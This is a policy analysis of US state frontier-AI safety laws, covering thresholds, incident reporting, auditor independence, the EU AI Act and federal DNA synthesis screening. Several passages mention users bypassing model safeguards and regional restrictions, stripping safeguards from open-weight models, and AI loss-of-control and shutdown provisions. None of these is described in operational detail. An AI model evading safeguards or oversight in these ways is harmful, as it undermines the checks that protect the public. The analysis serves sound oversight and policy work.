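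General-purpose models can also fall below the threshold. In October 2025, Singer and Phillips-Robins wrote that outside analysts thought only a few models exceeded it, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. DeepSeek's latest models did not exceed it, although US government testing had found their safeguards much easier to bypass than those of similar American models.

Better training methods will add to this group. Suppose a model needs 3 × 10^26 operations to reach some dangerous level of ability, and the computing required halves each year. Two years later, another company could reach the same level with 0.75 × 10^26 operations and have no obligations to the state. A fixed threshold therefore covers an ability when it first appears but stops covering it once it becomes cheap to develop and more people can offer it. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence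 Act* (2025) raises the opposite concern, that cheaper computing will push more developers over the threshold. The law could cover more companies every year and still miss the efficient ones.

The Legislature wrote in SB 53 that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that further legislation may then be necessary. It set the threshold by computing power partly because developers know roughly how much they will use before training starts. SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to consider, when it reviews the definitions each year, whether developers can tell in advance if they will be covered and whether outsiders could verify who is. A threshold based on dangerous abilities would fit the risk better, but a company would have to test its model before it knew whether the law required testing.

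New York's original RAISE Act partly addressed this by also covering models made by distillation, which means training a smaller model on the output of a larger one. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025), a model distilled from a frontier model counted as a frontier model itself if the computing cost more than $5 million. The amended Act drops this clause. Restoring it would cover some of the cheap copies of dangerous models, but companies routinely distil their own models into faster versions, and each of those would need its own paperwork. The clause would also be hard to enforce against people who distil a model without permission, because they have good reason to hide where their training data came from. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had disrupted illicit distillation of its models.

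SB 53 partly covers models below the threshold. Its whistleblower section covers dangers from any foundation model that a frontier developer makes, so a safety employee could report a small model that gives novices dangerous help. The state also encourages, but doesn't require, developers to report serious incidents with such models.

### Small companies, foreign companies and copied models

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection introduced the revenue threshold, initially $100 million, in an amendment meant to avoid overburdening start-ups. A company with 20 staff may not have the specialists needed to write a framework and test for catastrophic risk.

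But an AI company can raise billions from investors and train a leading model before it sells much. With revenue of $50 million, it would have only a smaller developer's duties, and wouldn't have to write a safety framework or say whether it had tested the model's ability to help with weapons. The revenue threshold also takes effect late, because it uses the previous calendar year's revenue. A company whose revenue grew from $400 million in 2026 to $5 billion in 2027 would not count as large until January 2028.

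Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* mentions a concern that companies will structure their operations to stay under $500 million in revenue, or keep their models just below the compute threshold. Moving a model into a small subsidiary won't get a company under the revenue limit, since the laws count the combined revenue of all entities under common control. But training a model with slightly less computing than the threshold would keep it outside the laws.

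New York's original Act avoided the revenue problem by using a company's total spending on training, with a threshold of $100 million. This test would immediately cover a rich start-up, as well as a non-profit that spent the same amount. Officials would have to rely on the company's own account of its computing costs, which are harder to check than sales.

It is also unclear whether a state can make foreign developers comply. The amended RAISE Act applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. SB 53 has no such limit, so it may apply outside California, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The biggest foreign companies are large enough to face the full set of duties. Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, has revenue far above the $500 million threshold, so those duties would apply to it if a Qwen model passed the compute threshold.

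In practice, a state's ability to enforce its law against a foreign developer depends largely on whether the developer has business, staff or property in the United States. A developer that sells access to customers in California can't easily ignore a lawsuit there, but one that posts its weights online for free and has no American staff or property could ignore the suit and the fine. A state could press American companies that host the files to remove them, but copies would remain elsewhere.

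The laws do not exempt American developers of open-weight models. The statutes define deploying a model as making it available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which includes publishing its weights. A large developer must therefore publish its assessments of catastrophic risk by the time it releases the weights. After that, the laws can do very little. Anyone who downloads the model and removes its safeguards has no duties under them, because a frontier developer is someone who has personally used, or intends to use, enough computing to pass the threshold, and removing safeguards takes far less.

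The original developer may not know that it has an incident to report. When Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act in 2025, her memo said that a report about a model modified by an unaffiliated third party could describe the limits of the developer's knowledge, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). This allowance is fair, but officials might get a report with very little in it.

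The *International AI Safety Report* estimated that the best open models were less than a year behind the best closed ones in February 2026. If that gap held and applied to dangerous help as well as to benchmarks, open models would have matched Claude Opus 4 by May 2026, when New York's law was not yet in effect. Opus 4 was the first model for which Anthropic could not rule out dangerous help to novices. On the same assumptions, open models would match Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic thought could significantly help well-resourced attackers, by June 2027, six months before Illinois starts requiring frameworks and audits. Benchmarks may exaggerate how close open models are on weapons, since a developer can leave dangerous biology out of the training data. Even so, the laws have only a short time to influence who can get a given level of help.

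The useful time to test an open-weight model is before its release. An early New York State Senate draft of the RAISE Act would have required developers to describe how their tests assessed whether modifying a model, or combining it with other software, could increase the risk of critical harm. The current laws let each developer decide whether to test a version without safeguards. Restoring the requirement would make the published results far more relevant to open-weight models. It would also add to the cost of releasing them, and some American developers might keep their weights private instead. Researchers who need an open model would then rely more on foreign ones that no state had required anyone to test.

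### What counts as a catastrophic risk

All three laws exclude risks from information "publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. This is sensible, because a developer shouldn't have to answer for what anyone could find in a library, and the California expert report advised looking at the danger that AI adds. How much the exclusion covers depends on what "substantially similar form" means, and three examples make that clearer.

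The exclusion clearly covers, for example, an answer to a user's question about the symptoms of a disease when that answer appears in any medical textbook.

Another user describes a failed experiment, uploads a photograph and asks what went wrong. The model uses these details to suggest a cause. Manuals list common causes of failure, but no manual contains a diagnosis of this person's experiment, so the exclusion probably doesn't apply. A developer could argue that the model only repeated one item from a public list, but that argument is weak if choosing the right item required expertise.

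The hardest example is a model that turns facts from 40 published papers into a plan. The exclusion for public information would cover all of the output if a court compared each fact separately with public sources, but none of it if the court compared the plan as a whole, because nobody had published such a plan. Comparing the whole plan seems the better reading, because SB 53 refers to the form of the information as well as its content, and courts must construe the law liberally to achieve its purposes. No court appears to have decided the point.

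The exclusion is narrower than it looks in two other ways. First, a developer can't rely on a rival's chatbot giving the same answer, because that chatbot is a foundation model too. The Beam trial, which compared one model with another, would therefore not show that a risk falls within the exclusion. Text that an AI wrote and someone then posted on an ordinary website is harder to classify. Second, the exclusion covers only information, and an agent that runs design software or laboratory equipment for its user does more than supply information.

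Legislators could settle the matter by adding that the exclusion doesn't apply when a model selects, combines or adapts public information in a way that materially helps the user. Developers would then need to judge how much this helps. Most would have to rely on expert opinion because laboratory trials are slow and expensive, and some would probably make their models refuse more legitimate questions to be safe.

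The other limit in the definition is the number of victims. An attack that killed or seriously injured 30 people would fall below the threshold of more than 50, so it would count only if it also caused more than $1 billion in property damage. A fall in share prices doesn't count towards that figure. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people and infected 17 others. If a frontier model helped with a similar attack today, its developer would probably not have to report it. An attack like the one on the Tokyo underground, which killed 13 people, would meet the threshold if it also seriously injured at least 38.

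The 50-casualty threshold has much less effect on what developers must assess in advance. A risk is catastrophic if the model could foreseeably contribute to more than 50 casualties, and a model that can help someone poison 30 people can often help them poison 100 in a more crowded place. A developer that found the ability to help with the smaller attack would therefore struggle to justify ignoring it.

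After an attack, officials count actual victims, so the casualty threshold can exclude serious cases. The casualties must come from a single incident, so five attacks that each injured 20 people would not qualify, even if the same person had used the same model for all of them. An attack meant to kill thousands that injured only 30 because the weapon malfunctioned would probably not qualify either, even though it would be a clear warning.

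The laws need some threshold for the number of victims, because without one they would cover every crime in which a chatbot played a part. The current threshold is also stricter on developers than the 100 victims in New York's early draft. But assessment and reporting don't have to share a threshold. A state could keep the current one for frameworks and require a report whenever a developer learns that its model gave expert-level help with a CBRN attack, whatever the number of victims. Such attacks are so rare that filing the reports would take little work. Most of the work would be in finding out what the model had contributed, perhaps from conversations that the developer had already deleted.

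### Attempts that fail

The five biological cases that Anthropic published in September 2026 are a good test of the incident rules, since SB 53 was in force during most of the period they cover. None appears to have been a critical safety incident. Nobody stole the model's weights, no catastrophic harm occurred, and Anthropic did not lose control of a model. Some users hid where they were or what they were doing, but the statute covers deception by a model, not by its users.

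Anthropic therefore disclosed the cases by choice, and decided what to share and when. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company described publication as its responsibility. Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* adds that it shared findings with governments and other AI companies where it thought this appropriate. Anthropic blocked the request linked to a military research institute in May and published the case on 10 September. If SB 53 had covered the case, California would have had a report by mid-June.

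Capital FM's *Anthropic blocks possible attempt to use AI to make biological weapons* reports that Google described a more explicit attempt the same week, in which a person tried to get a complete technical guide to making weaponised biological agents from Gemini, Google's AI model. SB 53 would not have required Google to report this attempt either if it caused no harm, so a state that relied only on mandatory reports could easily conclude that nobody was making such attempts.

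New York's original Act had a wider definition, which according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* included unauthorised use of a frontier model and critical failures of technical controls, if they gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Even this might not have covered all five cases. The users who got round Anthropic's regional restrictions were unauthorised, but a lawyer could dispute whether a grant application is demonstrable evidence of increased risk. The filters that allowed the virus application in the third case were working as designed, so it would be hard to call that a critical failure. The researcher in the second case used only Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. If those smaller models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, they aren't frontier models, and nothing anyone did with them would have been reportable. A safeguard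 that moves suspicious users to weaker models could therefore also exempt their activity from reporting.

Singer and Phillips-Robins write that the high bar gives companies less to do but may leave governments knowing too little to deal with later harms. The Carnegie report by Ziosi and others concludes that California needs to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

Requiring a report of every blocked request would go too far in the other direction. Filters stop many harmless questions, as Anthropic's efforts to reduce false alarms show. Reports about suspicious projects would also be numerous. Anthropic's 30-day search found about 35 research efforts, and at that rate one company would send the state more than 400 reports a year. Most would be about people who had done nothing wrong, and officials would have to find the few that mattered.

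A more workable duty would require developers to report only after they had investigated. A developer would tell the state in confidence when its staff had banned a user over suspected weapons work or found that a model had substantially helped such work. Judging by Anthropic's evidence, each large company might make a handful of reports a year. These reports would still put scientists under suspicion over conversations that may have an innocent explanation, so the state would need strict rules about who could see names.

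A duty to report misuse would also make a company that employs investigators seem less safe than one that never looks, because the investigators would find cases that the company has to report. To prevent this, a state would have to require developers to monitor for weapons-related misuse, which means having software, and sometimes people, read users' conversations. Such monitoring is impossible for open-weight models running on private computers.

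New York could probably act first, because the New York State Senate gave the state's new AI office power to consider extra reporting requirements by rule, while California's legislature would have to pass a new statute. A later New York Senate bill, which does not appear to have become law, would also require the office to review its regulations for gaps every year. But the office can't change the statute's definition of a frontier model, so a rule tied to that definition would still miss a researcher who used only a company's smaller models.

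## Whether outsiders can check what developers disclose

Even when the laws apply, a developer's report is useful only if the company tested its model competently and reported the results accurately, including the worst ones. Outsiders could challenge OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex because the framework and the model were public. Biological tests are harder to check because most of the records are private, and some should remain private.

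### What one system card leaves open

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports a trial of written plans in which biologists with AI scored higher than those with only the internet, but graders considered none of the plans fully viable.

Whether the graders' verdict is reassuring depends on why the plans failed, which the verdict alone does not show. The model came close to giving dangerous help if each plan contained a mistake that a competent laboratory would notice within a week, but it was much further away if only a leading specialist could have found the mistakes.

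To know which is true, a reader would need to know what the mistakes were, but publishing the mistakes in a plan for a biological weapon would also show what to correct. The exact task, the marking scheme and the best answers would likewise help a biologist judge the test, but might help an attacker too.

Software companies face a milder version of this conflict. They can fix a flaw and then publish the details, which are much less dangerous once users have installed the fix. But developing a new vaccine can take years, and many biological and chemical agents have no good countermeasure, so details about them may stay dangerous indefinitely.

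Many useful details are harmless, though, such as how many people took part in a trial, what they had studied, how long they worked, how widely their scores varied and whether the graders knew who had used AI. Meta left out even the average score from its Llama 4 trial. Public safety would be a weak reason for that omission, although a very high score might tell attackers which model to use. Reporting standards for chemical and biological tests already exist, but the state laws let developers decide most of the detail. The Carnegie report led by Scott Singer treats how detailed frameworks should be as a question California still has to settle.

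### Redactions and confidential filings

The laws deal with hazardous details mainly by letting developers redact them, and no official has to approve a redaction first. If a company states in a transparency report that it removed its test tasks for public safety, a reader can't tell whether the missing passage also contained an embarrassing result. An Attorney General could seek the full text in an investigation, but would first need a reason to open one.

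The other permitted grounds for redaction are harder to justify as protection against weapons. A company could claim that much of its testing method is a trade secret, or that publishing how often a filter fails would weaken its cybersecurity. Outsiders would need that failure rate to judge Anthropic's claim that its loosened biology filters are as robust as the old ones.

Confidential filing could solve part of this problem, because officials could read details that should not be public. But the filings that the three states now exempt from freedom-of-information requests are incident reports and summaries of internal risk. These would not normally include the records of a trial like the one on Mythos Preview, so officials still don't get enough detail to judge a biological test.

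A state office also can't receive some results at all. Parts of nuclear testing are classified, and only the federal government can clear someone to see them. A company could not lawfully send a classified result to an official in Sacramento who had no clearance, however secure the state's computers were. This matters less for biology, where a company's test results are usually its own and unclassified, so the state mainly needs secure storage and staff who can understand the results.

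Finding such staff may be difficult. California sends its filings to an emergency agency and New York to an office inside its financial regulator. An emergency agency may employ people who plan for chemical attacks, but few who know how to test an AI model. The offices can hire specialists, and one of the Carnegie report's writers has since joined California's. They will also need money, because testing models would cost a state much more than keeping a register of people who test them. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) gives a state estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for enrolling AI auditors and taking complaints about them, under an earlier draft of that bill. The same money would pay for between two and five laboratory trials the size of Hong and colleagues'.

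### What each level of access allows

An outsider could have one of three levels of access to a result like the one for Mythos Preview. The table assumes a confidential filing more detailed than any of the three laws now requires.

| Access | What the outsider sees | What they could conclude | What they would still have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public summary | Average scores, number of people, the graders' verdict | AI improved the written plans of a small group of biologists | That the task was a fair test, and that the company left out nothing important |
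| Confidential filing | Also the task, the marking scheme, the plans and their mistakes | Whether the marks were reasonable and how close the plans came to working | That the company supplied every relevant test and used a suitable version of the model |
| Supervised inspection | Also the original records and the model itself, with and without safeguards | Whether the result holds when someone else chooses the questions | That help on paper predicts success in a laboratory |

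An inspector can also publish a useful conclusion without the hazardous details. Suppose an inspector writes 300 dangerous requests that the developer has never seen, and the filter blocks all of them. The inspector can then be 95% confident that the filter misses fewer than 1% of requests of that kind. The public can learn that result, and who obtained it, without seeing any of the requests. But the result doesn't cover an attacker who words a request in a way the inspector didn't think of.

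None of the three laws appears to give state officials the right to test a model in this way. Illinois's law comes closest, since its auditors will be able to read a developer's unredacted documents.

### Why competence is hard to certify

Nobody has a table that converts a score on a biological test into a level of danger, like the published load tables that building inspectors use to check beams. Hong and colleagues' trial showed that scores and danger can diverge widely, since most novices using models with high written scores were still unable to complete the core laboratory tasks.

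In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of human control over AI, says it is very hard to know whether results apply outside the test setting. Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford, adds that results vary more when evaluators test a larger system or several AI agents together than when they test a model alone. A biological test of a chatbot may therefore be a poor guide to what the same model can do once it can run design software.

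Developers also write their own thresholds. An auditor might confirm that Anthropic had applied its CB-2 threshold correctly, but that would not settle whether the company should wait until a model can replace a world-leading specialist before treating it as dangerous for novel weapons.

A developer can also influence the result by choosing the evaluator. Suppose a model is dangerous and each evaluator has a 30% chance of missing the danger. If the company hires three who work independently, there is a 66% chance that at least one will write a reassuring report. The company can then mislead readers by featuring that report, even if every evaluator is honest. Leaving the other two evaluations out of its transparency report might break the ban on misleading statements, but someone outside the company would first have to find out that they existed. A duty to list every outside evaluation, including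 unfinished ones, would help, and it would reveal almost nothing useful to attackers.

NPR also reports that outside evaluators work under no uniform rules and have much less power than the companies they assess. In September 2026, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter supporting standards for independent evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

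### Illinois's audits and California's verifiers

Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. This should make it harder for a company to falsely claim that it used a safeguard. It will do less to show whether the company's tests were any good. The auditor checks compliance, and much of what the company must comply with is its own framework, so a developer with a weak framework could still do well in the audit.

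California has started by regulating the people who do the checking. In September 2026 Governor Newsom signed SB 813, by state senator Jerry McNerney, and AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. Under the final text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency will designate "independent verification organizations" that have shown expertise in assessing AI risks. Applicants must describe their qualifications and the tests they propose to use. The agency must write procedures for suspending or removing an organisation, taking account of conflicts of interest, false statements, poor cybersecurity and other failings.

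No developer has to hire one of these organisations. Senator Jerry McNerney's office describes SB 813 as a "voluntary flexible framework". The agency must state publicly that publishing its criteria is not an endorsement of any AI model. A company would be overstating the result if it advertised its product as approved by California because a designated organisation had tested it.

According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813*, an earlier draft of the Act would have had audits include an assessment against an "advanced safety standard" as well as a check that a system complied with state law. The final Act defines an audit more narrowly, as a check of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. But organisations can qualify without doing compliance audits, so a group that specialises in testing biological capabilities could still apply.

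AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), only registered auditors will be able to sell or conduct audits covered by the law from 1 January 2029. Auditors must avoid financial ties that would impair their independence and must not retaliate against employees who report wrongdoing. The agency can investigate violations, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General.

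Newsom then brought the agency's deadlines forward in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on 18 September. The agency must now publish the criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027, eight months before the statutory deadline. The deadline for the register is now 1 December 2027, more than a year early. An executive order can't change the statute, so unregistered auditors can still work until 2029. Both new deadlines fall after Newsom leaves office, and the next governor could change them.

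The order gives several reasons for acting, including "apparent attempts by individuals to use AI products to create bioweapons". This is a stronger claim than Anthropic made about its five cases, since Anthropic did not say that the scientists intended harm, but it fits the attempt that Google described that month.

Newsom also asked for recommendations by 16 November on whether California should:

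- place verification organisations inside large developers' laboratories to carry out periodic audits and evaluations
- require independent verification of safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments
- require a tested way to shut a model down
- make developers report more incidents in which they lose control of a model

The order did not address whether developers should have to report more attempts to misuse models for weapons, even though it cited such attempts as a reason for acting.

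The recommendations have now appeared in the agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. The report is dated 16 November, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, and Newsom released it two days later. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists the four outside advisers as Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich.

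The report proposes that the state set minimum standards and require independent testing while companies train, develop and deploy their models. Licensed verification organisations would turn the standards into test procedures, get sufficient access to the models and give regulators unredacted findings. For biological risk, this would be a much bigger change than SB 813, because a developer would no longer be the sole judge of whether its tests were good enough, and officials could see the mistakes in a trial's plans as well as the average scores.

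All of this needs legislation. Lawmakers can propose bills from 7 December 2026, according to CalMatters, and any that pass will probably go to Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, not Newsom. The bills would have to define how much access is "sufficient". An auditor who can use only the public version of a model can test its safeguards but can't measure what the model would do if they failed.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

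Independent evaluators sign contracts with the companies they assess, and Bauer-Kahan told Jefferson Public Radio that this can create a conflict of interest. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that evaluators are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so the companies keep working with them.

Even an investigation of a serious failure can depend on the company that caused it. METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI provided free, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article republished by Senator Jerry McNerney's office. METR used a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack. The free credits don't show that METR softened its findings, but if OpenAI had refused to provide them, an evaluator that could not afford them would have had to do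 a smaller investigation.

SB 813 lets verification organisations charge the companies they assess market rates, but bans fees that depend on the result. The Dispatch's *Don't Outsource AI Governance Just Yet*, which discussed an early draft of the bill, compared private AI regulators with credit rating agencies and asked whether they might lead to another crisis like that of 2008. The ban on result-based fees is a weak defence against this. Rating agencies felt pressure to give good ratings even without a bonus for doing so, because a dissatisfied client could take its next security to a competitor. An AI auditor has few possible clients, so losing one could hurt it more.

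The November report suggests a better remedy, that California consider assigning auditors itself. A company could still complain about a strict auditor but could not simply replace it. The state would have to match each auditor's expertise to the model, which may be difficult if only a few organisations can test biological capabilities.

Because there are few specialists, the prospect of a job with the company they audit can also put pressure on auditors. An early version of AB 1405 would have stopped auditors from accepting a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final law bans them from seeking or accepting one only while they are taking part in the audit. The longer ban might have discouraged scarce experts from becoming auditors, but without it an auditor can write a favourable report and apply to the company as soon as their work on the audit ends.

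### Whether auditors would know enough

A general AI auditor may be good at checking records but know nothing about viruses. SB 813 does little to prevent such an auditor from assessing biological risks. Early drafts required applicants to explain how they would deal with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, but the final text names no particular danger and refers only to "sufficient technical expertise". An organisation could therefore earn its designation through work on discrimination or cybersecurity and then assess a biological trial.

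The agency could fix this without a new law by making its criteria specific to each type of risk. A verifier of biological risks might have to employ virologists and people who have run trials with human participants, while a financial auditor could check whether the company had kept its promises about staffing and approvals. Working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing companies will advise on the criteria. The engineers know how the models work, but their employers will benefit from tests that are easy to pass.

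Evaluators can already find errors that a developer missed, though they can't yet certify that a model is safe, and some critics may prefer to wait until the science improves. Rodriguez and colleagues did something similar with the notebooks and chat logs from Hong's trial. Their work shows how much a second group can learn from detailed records, even after competent researchers have published their own analysis.

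### Liability and leaks

Developers might use a favourable audit to avoid responsibility for harm. The first AI-related draft of SB 813 would have made certification a defence against claims for injury or property damage. A later draft would have required courts to presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit that followed a recognised standard is relevant evidence but does not decide the case.

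Dropping this protection made it easier for victims to sue, but it also removed the main reason for a company to volunteer for verification. A developer that hires a verifier under SB 813 now gets little legal benefit from a good result, and a bad result creates a document that an opponent might use against it. Mandatory verification would solve this, because careful companies would no longer be the only ones taking that risk.

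It is also unclear what should happen to a verifier that misses a serious danger. No small organisation could pay for the damage caused by a pandemic, and few would accept the work if they were liable for it. The agency could more realistically revoke the verifier's designation, especially if it can show that the verifier ignored evidence or kept poor records.

Wider access also increases the chance of a leak. If each organisation holding a dangerous document has an independent 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is about 5% with five organisations and 18% with 20. A verifier's access to the model may need even more protection than the documents, because measuring what the model can do may require a version without safeguards, the version an attacker would most want.

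Placing verifiers in the developer's laboratory would reduce both dangers, because the hazardous documents and the unprotected model could stay there. But working beside the developer's staff every day might make the verifiers more sympathetic to them, so the state would have reason to rotate the verifiers.

Sending unredacted findings to regulators would create another store of sensitive material. California's exemptions from public-records law probably don't cover these findings, so legislators would need to write a new exemption. They could also let officials read the most dangerous details at the company and keep only the conclusions. A breach of the regulator's records would then expose less, but officials would have to go back to the company for the evidence if a dispute arose later.

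## Controls that act where disclosure does not, and the role of federal law

An audit can confirm that a model is dangerous without stopping its release. Other controls act more directly, some before a company releases a model, some when a person asks it for help or orders materials, and some only after an attack. Many depend on national governments.

### Conditions on release

SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, contained the general duty to reduce risk that SB 53 lacks. It would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, which included mass casualties from a CBRN weapon. It would also have prohibited them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm, and allowed the Attorney General to ask a court to stop them.

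The word "unreasonable" would have left a lot to judges. A developer could have cited Hong and colleagues' finding of no large effect in the laboratory, and the state could have cited evidence that biologists score much higher on written plans when they have AI. In his veto message, Newsom made a different objection, that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous and that a law aimed only at the largest could give the public false confidence. SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations, so his objection applies to it too. However, a law that only requires disclosure does less damage if it targets the wrong models.

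The European Union's AI Act goes further than any of the three state laws. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must then test the model, assess and mitigate the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which requires them to always assess four risks, including CBRN weapons, and to decide in advance how much risk is acceptable.

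These duties began in August 2025, and the Act gave the European Commission power to enforce them from August 2026. The Commission can evaluate a model itself, order the developer to reduce a risk, and restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $65 billion, the maximum would be $1.95 billion. The three American states could together seek at most about $10 million for a missing filter and a false statement about it.

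The EU still relies on developers to propose their own risk limits, though officials can challenge those limits. The EU's rules for general-purpose models don't cover a genome model that outputs only genetic sequences. The European Commission also can't recall copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

### Government testing

Government testers can choose questions the developer has never seen, and for nuclear weapons they can use classified answers. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), test frontier models under voluntary agreements with the companies. The White House's confidential framework of August 2026 is also voluntary.

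A company can decline a voluntary test, or take it and release the model despite a bad result. Making the test compulsory would solve only the first problem, unless the law also specified what must happen after a bad result.

Laboratory trials like Hong and colleagues' are too slow to run before every release. A permanent facility could avoid some of the delay by keeping its staff, equipment and ethics approvals in place between trials. That would be a useful role for the UK's AI Biosecurity Lab. Officials could then compare laboratory results with written test scores for the same models, which would help them interpret a new model's high score on a written test.

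Governments can also test an open-weight model after its release, as American officials did with DeepSeek's, and warn people about it, but they can't withdraw it.

### Verified access for scientists

Verified access, which Anthropic uses for its Mythos models, lets a developer keep strict filters for the public without blocking scientists whose identity and work it has checked. Disclosure alone leaves the developer to choose one filter setting for all users.

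Verification can establish who someone is, but is much less useful for judging what they intend. The biodefence researcher whom investigators blamed for the 2001 letter attacks would have passed any credential check. So would most scientists in a secret state programme, if the developer offered its service in their country. Verification is more useful against people like Aum Shinrikyo's members, who had no respectable institution behind them, but it may also exclude honest scientists at small or little-known laboratories.

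None of the three state laws requires verified access, and each company sets its own rules for it. Verified access does not restrict the use of models that anyone can download.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Someone who wants to build a virus from a computer file needs its genetic material. Many scientists order DNA from companies that make it to specification. A company that screens its orders compares each sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins and checks the customer before deciding whether to fill the order. Because the company can see both what is being ordered and who is ordering it, IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* calls synthetic DNA the most promising place to intervene.

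DNA screening works the same way whichever model gave the advice, and even if no model did. A user refused by one chatbot can try another company's, but still has to obtain the DNA. Screening therefore also guards against misuse of open-weight and specialised biological models, which the state AI laws barely cover. It has no effect on chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons.

*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces nucleic acid screening efforts back to 2002, when scientists made a virus by chemical synthesis. In the mid-2000s, private groups developed screening software that suppliers could choose to use. Jason Gammack, who runs a DNA company, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that the arrangement is still largely an honour system. He explains that screening costs money, delays orders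 and sometimes means turning a customer away, so a supplier that skips it can win business from one that doesn't.

Nobody seems to know exactly how much DNA goes unscreened. The industry's screening consortium estimated in 2017 that its members had about 80% of the world's commercial capacity, and the Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* infers that the remaining fifth was unscreened. That inference may be too pessimistic, since a company can screen without joining the consortium. The 80% estimate is also nearly a decade old.

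In June 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking Congress to require all DNA manufacturers to screen orders and keep records that would let investigators trace them, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) describes screening as a rare point of consensus among scientists, technologists and security experts. The AI executives give up little by supporting the requirement, because the burden would fall mainly on DNA suppliers.

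### The federal rules of November 2026

The White House issued its National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening on 5 November 2026. It replaced the *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), issued by OSTP, the White House science office, under President Biden. That framework directed funding agencies to make their grantees buy only from suppliers that followed its practices. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace it, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The new policy came out 15 months after his deadline.

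The fullest account comes from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological security. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the policy applies to anyone who receives federal life sciences funding, directly or through another recipient. They may buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA inside a laboratory, only from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must:

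- put every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code, through screening software that NIST has verified
- verify its customers
- report orders that raise concerns it can't resolve
- keep records for at least eight years

A new benchtop machine must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions NIST has checked. For these machines, the 2024 framework covered only sales. NIST will also write the standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences, and test suppliers and screeners with simulated attempts to get past them. Previously, suppliers mostly vouched for themselves. Screeners must report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI.

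The penalties are heavier than those in the state AI laws. A recipient that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. A university that receives $300 million a year in federal grants could therefore lose up to $1.5 billion. The policy also ties compliance to the False Claims Act, the federal law against defrauding the government.

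*Science* summed up the response as "tempered praise", in a line reprinted in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王方, 2026), a Chinese-language account of the *Science* article, gives the views of three experts, including Drew Endy of Stanford University and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Endy called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Esvelt said the policy deserved credit and would make DNA harder to misuse.

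Esvelt thinks some key terms in the policy are still vague and that a determined person could exploit the minimum length for screening. He also expects the policy to create a great deal of extra work for institutions' biosafety officers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the policy applies only in the United States, and that there are ways to make a dangerous pathogen without ordering synthetic DNA. Many benchtop machines are already in laboratories, and the policy encourages manufacturers to buy them back or exchange them but doesn't require it.

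Endy worries that NIST must do a lot of work quickly without assured funding. The rules phase in over 340 days and take full effect in October 2027. If NIST can't verify enough screeners by then, either researchers will have trouble getting ordinary DNA or the government will have to relax its timetable.

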